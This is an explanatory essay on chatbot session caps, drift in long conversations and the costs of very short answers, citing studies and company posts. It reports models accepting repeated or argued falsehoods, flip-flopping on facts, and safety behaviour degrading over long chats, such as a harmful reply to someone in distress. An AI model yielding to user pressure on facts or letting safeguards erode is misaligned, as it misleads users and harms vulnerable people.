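| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
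| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The last two rows come from Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. Microsoft also made the cap less disruptive. It added a turn counter because users could not easily tell when a session was about to end, and by June they could continue a conversation that had reached an earlier limit.

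gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains how Microsoft could relax the cap so soon. The model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, so Microsoft introduced a tagging system that helped it keep track of who had said what. If that account is right, the cap gave Microsoft time to repair a cause of the problem. Microsoft listed the cap among its safety measures in April, but its posts do not give the rate of bad replies before and after, so it is hard to tell how much the cap helped.

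### When a cap reduces errors

Ending a session early doesn't reduce errors if the user simply continues in a new one. Let h(t) be the chance of a bad reply at turn t. The expected number of bad replies in a session of T turns is

h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T).

Suppose a user needs 20 useful replies and h is always 1%. One long session gives 0.20 bad replies on average. With a five-turn cap, if the user spends the first turn of each session after the first restating the problem, the work takes five sessions and 24 turns. The average rises to 0.24 bad replies, so the cap makes the outcome slightly worse.

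A cap can help if the risk rises during a session. If h(t) is 0.2% multiplied by t, one session of 20 turns gives an average of 0.42 bad replies, while the five short sessions give 0.14 in total, even with the restating. These numbers are invented to illustrate why an experiment needs to measure whether errors become more frequent as a conversation goes on, and how soon.

### One hundred falsehoods, repeated

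For *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), University of Arizona researchers Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them up to 50 times in the same chat. According to Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions.

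In 34 of the 100 sequences, GPT-3.5 switched back and forth between rejecting and accepting the statement, a pattern the researchers call reverberation. It must therefore have accepted at least 34 statements at some point, nearly twice the final count. Some switching would happen by chance even in short conversations, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Asking about each statement in 50 separate chats would show how much switching to expect from chance alone.

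The other six models did much better. Across the seven, agreement rates ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. These are shares of responses, not of statements (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). If each model gave 5,000 responses (100 statements, 50 times each), Claude's rate amounts to four errors, which matches the number in Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*.

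The ranking changed when the researchers argued for the false statements instead of repeating them. They used false citations, apparently logical reasons and an urgent tone, according to *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu*, a Czech report on the study by Centrum.cz. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.0% to 22.2% and Claude's from 0.08% to 3.5%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain because the model often replied sarcastically, and Kelley notes in *Study*, the university's account of the research, that such replies were hard to interpret. Still, the content of a user's messages seems to matter at least as much as repetition.

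All seven models were old by the time the study appeared, and few users would repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that a square has five sides, 50 times. A more realistic risk is that a user keeps returning to a mistaken belief about an obscure subject. All the models were more vulnerable on such subjects, where users are also less likely to notice an error.

### Drift within a few turns

A cap of 20 or 30 turns would not prevent much of the drift that researchers have measured, because drift can begin within a few turns. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tracked how models' answers changed under pressure from a user. When the first answer was wrong, up to 50% of answers changed by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% when it was right. Even Bing's original five-turn cap would have allowed all four turns. Some of the changed answers may have been corrections, but Claude's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a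 set of difficult multiple-choice questions, fell in every subject.

*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* found something similar when AI agents with political personas talked to each other. The researchers varied the length of the conversations from one to 20 messages, and most models showed unwarranted changes of opinion after only a few messages.

Repetition can also influence a model within a single turn. *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024) repeated the same false information up to ten times in one prompt before asking a question. The more often it appeared, the more confident the models became in their wrong answers. A user could do the same by pasting in a long document that repeats a rumour, which would count as only one turn towards a cap.

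Persuasion can do more damage than plain repetition. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models against both misleading arguments and valid corrections. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 55.85% to 27.32%, according to A*STAR, the Singapore research agency. In the Arizona study, the same model had agreed with only 0.5% of the repeated falsehoods. The tasks differ, since a model has more reason to doubt its answer to an exam question than to doubt that a square has four sides. But simply making a model more stubborn would also make it worse at accepting valid corrections, and a turn cap cuts short valid corrections as well as misleading persuasion.

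OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or after how many messages.

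### Requests that arrive in pieces

A conversation can go wrong even when the user doesn't pressure the model. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) divided instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Models did 39% worse on average across six tasks than when they received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces together in one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause.

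In the duck problem, for example, a user first asks how much Janet makes a day from 16 eggs at $2 each, and only later mentions that she eats three and bakes with four. A model that immediately answers "$32" has assumed that she sells them all. It should revise the figure when it receives the new facts, but Laban and colleagues found that models tended to rely too much on their earlier attempts. They also found that overlong answers worsened the problem by introducing more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had said.

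The models could usually still do the task, but much less reliably. Their best results fell only a little, while the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task grew a lot. The loss appeared even when the instruction came in just two pieces, so a turn cap would prevent it only if it allowed a single turn. A shorter early reply might help by leaving less for the model to build on, but asking for the missing information, as in "How many does she sell?", would be better still.

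### The costs of a cap

If a session is capped at five turns, a clarifying question such as "Which Harriet Penrow do you mean?" uses up a fifth of the conversation. Models already seldom ask such questions, partly because human raters tend to prefer an immediate answer, and a tight cap gives users the same preference. It also encourages users to request everything at once, which should help if they state their requirements more fully, but may also lead to longer and less accurate replies.

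Losing context can also cause errors. A user might tell the chatbot in the second turn that they take an ACE inhibitor, then ask in the sixth whether ibuprofen is safe. If the cap has cleared the conversation in between, the model no longer has that information, and its answer may well be yes. A user in distress may also take the end of the chat as a rejection, no matter how much the safeguards have weakened by then.

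### Milder measures

Users can start a fresh session voluntarily. This removes false statements and bad guesses that the conversation introduced, but not errors the model learned in training. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 factual questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked again. Continuing to ask up to the fifth turn corrected two of the answers, and a fresh chat corrected none. Correcting such errors usually requires outside information, such as the right answer from a user.

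The Arizona study looks more encouraging, but accounts of it conflict. Financial Express reports that the researchers started new conversations and showed the models their earlier mistaken responses, and that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them. Digital Trends reports that GPT-3.5 corrected only 32% of its mistakes and Claude corrected none of its four. But Centrum.cz says the researchers supplied the correct information when they asked again. If they did, the result is poor evidence that starting a new conversation is enough by itself to get mistakes corrected.

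Starting a new chat also removes less of the earlier context when the chatbot remembers previous chats. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a review of AI's influence on people's beliefs, notes that such memory lets themes recur and develop instead of resetting. It adds that longer histories make models more likely to adopt the user's framing and language. A user who wants an independent second opinion would therefore do better to turn memory off first.

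Restating the request keeps what the user needs and can leave out the model's earlier guesses. Laban and colleagues found that a final message repeating all the user's requirements recovered only part of the lost performance, since the failed attempts were still in the conversation. They suggest gathering the requirements into one message and starting a new conversation with it. Software could prepare that message for the user to check, which would avoid much of the inconvenience of a cap. The message would have to leave out doubtful claims, or it would carry the drift into the new session.

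Software might also offer a restart only when a conversation is going wrong, but the model's confidence is a poor signal for this. In *Not One Belief*, the confidence that Qwen2.5-7B stated in words fell as the user kept talking, even when the model's accuracy was steady or improving. The probability it assigned to its answers often rose over the same turns.

OpenAI announced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A reminder lets the user finish useful work and may help someone who has lost track of time. But it doesn't change the text that the model receives, so a user who dismisses it continues a conversation with the same accumulated mistakes.

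Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in the same month, for rare cases in which a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for harmful content after several refusals. The user can still start a new chat or edit an earlier message. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models, and directed Claude not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Unlike a cap, the feature does not limit how long ordinary users can talk to the model, but it would not stop a polite user from talking a model into a false belief.

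## What terse answers cost the user

A short reply can be entirely true and still lead the user into a mistake by leaving something out. A reply is useful if the user can do something with it, such as make a decision, finish a job or check a claim, without coming to harm. This is different from how much the user likes it. Someone may enjoy a friendly 300-word answer and act on the one false statement in it, or be annoyed by a single line that was all they needed.

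### What short answers leave out

Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a toilet, and the model replies:

> Pour a cup of white vinegar into the bowl, leave it for an hour, then scrub and flush. Never use vinegar with bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

A hard cap of 18 words would delete the warning about bleach without cutting any sentence short. The capped reply would have a factual precision of 100%. Its completeness would fall, but the warning counts no more toward that measure than the advice to flush does. A user who had put bleach in the bowl that morning would need the warning far more than the advice to flush.

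An instruction to be brief doesn't have to have this effect. "Vinegar for an hour, then scrub. Never with bleach" is half as long as the capped reply and keeps the warning. The 12-word warning in the full reply takes three seconds to read at 240 words a minute, or 50 minutes in total for a thousand readers. It is worth that time if it stops even one of them from mixing vinegar and bleach.

A length cap can also cut off the answer itself when the model doesn't give it first. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the parts of 500 model replies by hand. The core answer did not come first in about 19% of them, usually because the model opened with pleasantries or scene-setting.

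Short replies can drop several kinds of content, and each loss has a different effect:

| Left out | Example | What the user can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Harriet Penrow's gold medal | Learn it without asking again |
| Condition | The result held for 26 weeks | Judge whether it applies to them |
| Warning | Never with bleach | Avoid the harm |
| Reason | A metre is 100 centimetres | Check the answer, or work out the next one |
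| Source | The name of the trial | Verify the claim without relying on the model |

Missing facts are the easiest loss to count, and there can be many of them. Even ideal early stopping removed 58% of the correct facts from Llama 2's biographies. Missing conditions and warnings are more dangerous, because a user who wants more facts about Penrow can ask for them but may not know to ask about a condition or warning.

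### Qualifications lost in summaries

Summaries are a good place to look for missing conditions because researchers can compare each one with its original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles, and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the originals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

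One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original reported that, over 26 weeks, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo did in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the word "safe".

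Lack of space doesn't explain the model's claim, which is 18 words long, the same length as "Weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes."

The next table covers summaries of 100 medical abstracts and gives the share with at least one broad conclusion. Twenty percent of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
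|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test that explanation. A developer can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a request for a short summary will restore the missing conditions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, looked more promising. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

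The share of Llama 3.3's summaries that contained a broad conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, or to about four and a half times the original share. The paper describes the summaries as 39 times more likely to contain one, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the increase sound more dramatic than it is.

The measure also depends heavily on grammar. The paper defines statements about whole categories as being in the present tense, and recommendations usually are too, so a summary can count as broader merely because it reports a result in the present tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries with a new broad conclusion equals the number that switched from past to present tense, whatever the prompt. Changing "did not" to "does not" in a sentence about whether coffee affects the heartbeat is a much smaller fault than leaving out a dose.

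Grammar is only part of the explanation, however. GPT-4 Turbo turned specific findings into statements about whole categories in 51 of 200 summaries and did the reverse in 17.

Tense may also explain part of the difference between models and people. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Medical journals often prefer the past tense for results, and the experts may have followed that convention.

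The experiment doesn't show whether asking for brevity would make the omissions worse, because its prompts asked for a plain summary, step-by-step work or accuracy, not for different lengths. The effect could go either way. A shorter summary has less room for conditions, but it also has fewer sentences in which a broad claim could occur, and one such claim was enough to count. Mohammadi reported errors from forcing qualified statements into a yes or no, which suggests that very short answers are risky, but that study did not vary length either. A proper test would have the same models summarise the same abstracts in 30, 100 and 300 words, then count how many of the original conditions survived.

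### Longer explanations and unearned trust

Long answers have a drawback too, because people trust them more than they should. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the experiment on length, 179 people each judged answers to 40 questions. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

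Each answer came in three lengths. The long explanations, written without a length instruction, had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short explanations, the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible, and it used 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The answer to a question was the same at every length, so the extra words could not make it more accurate.

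Confidence rose with each increase in length, but people did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person rated a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did.

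The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and those who judged trivia answers were told not to look anything up. A physicist could have checked a long explanation of two colliding carts for mistakes. The finding therefore applies to people who cannot check the reasoning, a group that includes many but not all chatbot users.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result. When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700. The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it is weaker evidence about answer length.

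The most encouraging result for short answers is that the phrase "I am not sure" strongly lowered people's confidence for every model and both types of question. The experiment used the phrase regardless of whether the model was unsure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which it matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's advice to keep caveats short may therefore do little harm, provided that the model still includes them and does so when it is unsure.

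Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help people find a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right in 33% of cases, while the model's had been right in 39% of those same cases. A caveat is more useful if the user can consult another source.

### Fluency is not length

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises research in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. Users evidently let good style make up for errors. But studies of style are weak evidence about length, because a reply of any length can be curt or warm. The curt system would not necessarily have won more trust by writing more.

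Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* reports a Penn State experiment in which 477 people used a health chatbot that sometimes gave them false information. The warm version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually. People trusted it more than the flat version, even when it was wrong. The two versions differed in several ways, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

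The experiment is more useful on the value of sources. Merely offering a button to verify a claim had almost no effect, but people who used it found the false information much less credible. Half of the participants used the button when free to choose. The other half would probably have ignored a source at the end of an answer, though including one takes only a few words.

### Why ratings favour long answers

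Developers often compare models by asking a person or another model which of two replies is better. Both kinds of judge tend to favour the longer reply, which is sometimes the better one. But a person who compares replies without checking them is in much the same position as the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and may take length for a sign of accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may also mark down hedged or very precise answers. If raters do both, training on their ratings could produce long replies that still leave out important conditions.

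Length-controlled scoring tries to estimate which model would win if the replies were equally long. In a simple version, P is the probability that model A's reply beats model B's, and d is how much longer A's reply is, in hundreds of words:

log(P / (1 − P)) = q + b × d

A computer estimates q and b from many pairs of replies. b measures how much the judges' preference shifts with length, and q is A's advantage when the lengths are equal. In an invented example, A wins 60% of the time when its replies are 100 words longer, and b is 0.5. The left-hand side is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so q is about −0.09. At equal length, A would win only about 48% of the time.

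The correction can also penalize a model for being careful. If A's replies are longer because they include warnings such as the one about bleach, and the judges prefer them for that reason, b will be large and A will lose points. OpenAI's length penalty on HealthBench is somewhat safer, because that test also checks answers against a list of desirable points. A model that drops an important warning to save space can lose more points than it gains if the warning is on the list.

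### What brevity saves

Models often write far more than a factual question needs. Poddar and colleagues gave 12 models questions from five collections and compared the replies with mostly human-written reference answers. On questions taken from Google searches, the reference answers averaged 27 tokens. GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 142, and those of some small open models ran to several hundred.

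In one set of hand-labelled replies, the core answer made up only about 42% of the text, helpful extra information 21% and explanation 11.5%. About 18% was irrelevant and 5% was pleasantries, so nearly a quarter of the text could have been cut without any loss to the user. Much of the irrelevant text came from Phi-3 and Llama 3 models, and newer models may well have less to cut.

Adding "Answer briefly" shortened replies by about 38% on average. Asking for only the minimal answer shortened them by about 60% and reduced energy use by 28%. In the best case, replies were 88% shorter and used 58% less energy. Energy use falls less than length, presumably because the model still has to process the question.

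Poddar and colleagues measured how much the wording of replies overlapped with reference answers. Shorter replies contained only slightly less of the reference text and much less other text, so their quality seemed to hold up. But this measure cannot detect the loss of a warning that the reference answer never contained. The researchers also found that telling Gemma 2 to leave out conversational text sometimes made it leave out explanations too.

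In one of their examples, a user asks how to connect an iPhone to an LG television. When prompted for the minimal answer, Gemma's answer was to use AirPlay 2 and make sure that the television supported it. The longer reply to "Answer briefly" left out that condition and began with instructions to turn on Miracast, which iPhones do not use. The shorter reply was more useful, so word count alone would have been a poor guide to usefulness.

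Shortening answers reduces total output less for reasoning models. For two small DeepSeek models, reasoning made up 53% to 74% of the output on two sets of questions. If the visible answer became 60% shorter and the reasoning stayed the same, total output would fall by 16% to 29%. Cutting a 300-word biography of Harriet Penrow to 50 words saves the reader about a minute at 240 words a minute.

Poddar and colleagues argue for short answers by default, with more detail for users who ask. If the short replies are 60% shorter than the full versions, the model writes less text overall as long as fewer than 60% of users go on to request the full version. A sensible default would leave out background and examples, which users can ask for, but keep warnings, because a user who has never heard of chlorine gas will not ask about it.

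### A word limit in Claude Code

A length limit can also harm work that the user never reads closely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a Claude model edits files and runs other software through tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a limit that the company added to the tool's standing instructions on 16 April 2026 to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The model had to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail".

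Anthropic had tested a length limit in Claude Code's instructions for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. The limit had caused a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

This is modest evidence of harm, though it comes from a company with good reason to want shorter output. The loss appeared in one test, Anthropic does not say whether 3% means percentage points, and it attributes the damage to the limit combined with other changes to the instructions. The limit cannot have caused the early complaints, which began in March, before it existed. Anthropic traced those to two other changes, one that lowered the default reasoning effort and one with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

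The 25-word limit on text between tool calls is the more likely cause, at least in principle. That text stays in the conversation, where the model can use it as working notes, much as it uses "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" in the duck problem. The limit on the final reply applies after most of the work is done, and only that limit allowed the model to write more when a task required it. This is a guess, because Anthropic did not publish separate results for the two limits.

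Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions, and to introduce changes gradually if they might affect quality. A smaller developer could at least run its own hardest tasks with and without a length limit and compare the results, since easy tasks may not reveal a loss of quality.

Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the reasoning effort setting clearer, but most users kept the default. Likewise, if a developer makes short replies the default, many users will probably never change it, even when longer replies would suit them better.

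### A patient, a pharmacist and a programmer

A novice with a medical question has the most to lose when an answer leaves out a condition on its advice. Ordinary chatbot replies to health questions already do badly. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports on a February 2025 audit in which experts judged 49.6% of five chatbots' answers to 50 health questions problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The questions covered subjects that attract misinformation, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower, and newer models may do better.

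LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports on an audit in which chatbots answered loaded questions without adequate caveats and rarely refused. The audit did not compare answers of different lengths, but longer answers of the same kind would not obviously have helped. The answers were about as hard to read as material for second- to fourth-year university students, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references. A patient would do better with a few plain sentences that give the answer, the main caveat and when to see a doctor.

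A pharmacist who wants to confirm the dose of dulaglutide in that trial needs only "0.75 or 1.5 mg, once a week". The pharmacist already knows the conditions that a patient would need to be told, and would notice an implausible dose. A source would still be worth a few extra words. A refusal that advises asking a pharmacist would not help this user.

A programmer can often do without the explanation, because running the code will reveal many mistakes, but some mistakes do damage as soon as the code runs. Suppose a programmer asks how to undo the latest commit (saved version) in Git, a tool that records versions of code. The command `git reset --hard HEAD~1` does this, but it also erases uncommitted changes to tracked files. A terse answer that gives only this command is correct but could destroy a day's work. The equally short `git reset --soft HEAD~1` undoes the commit and keeps the changes.
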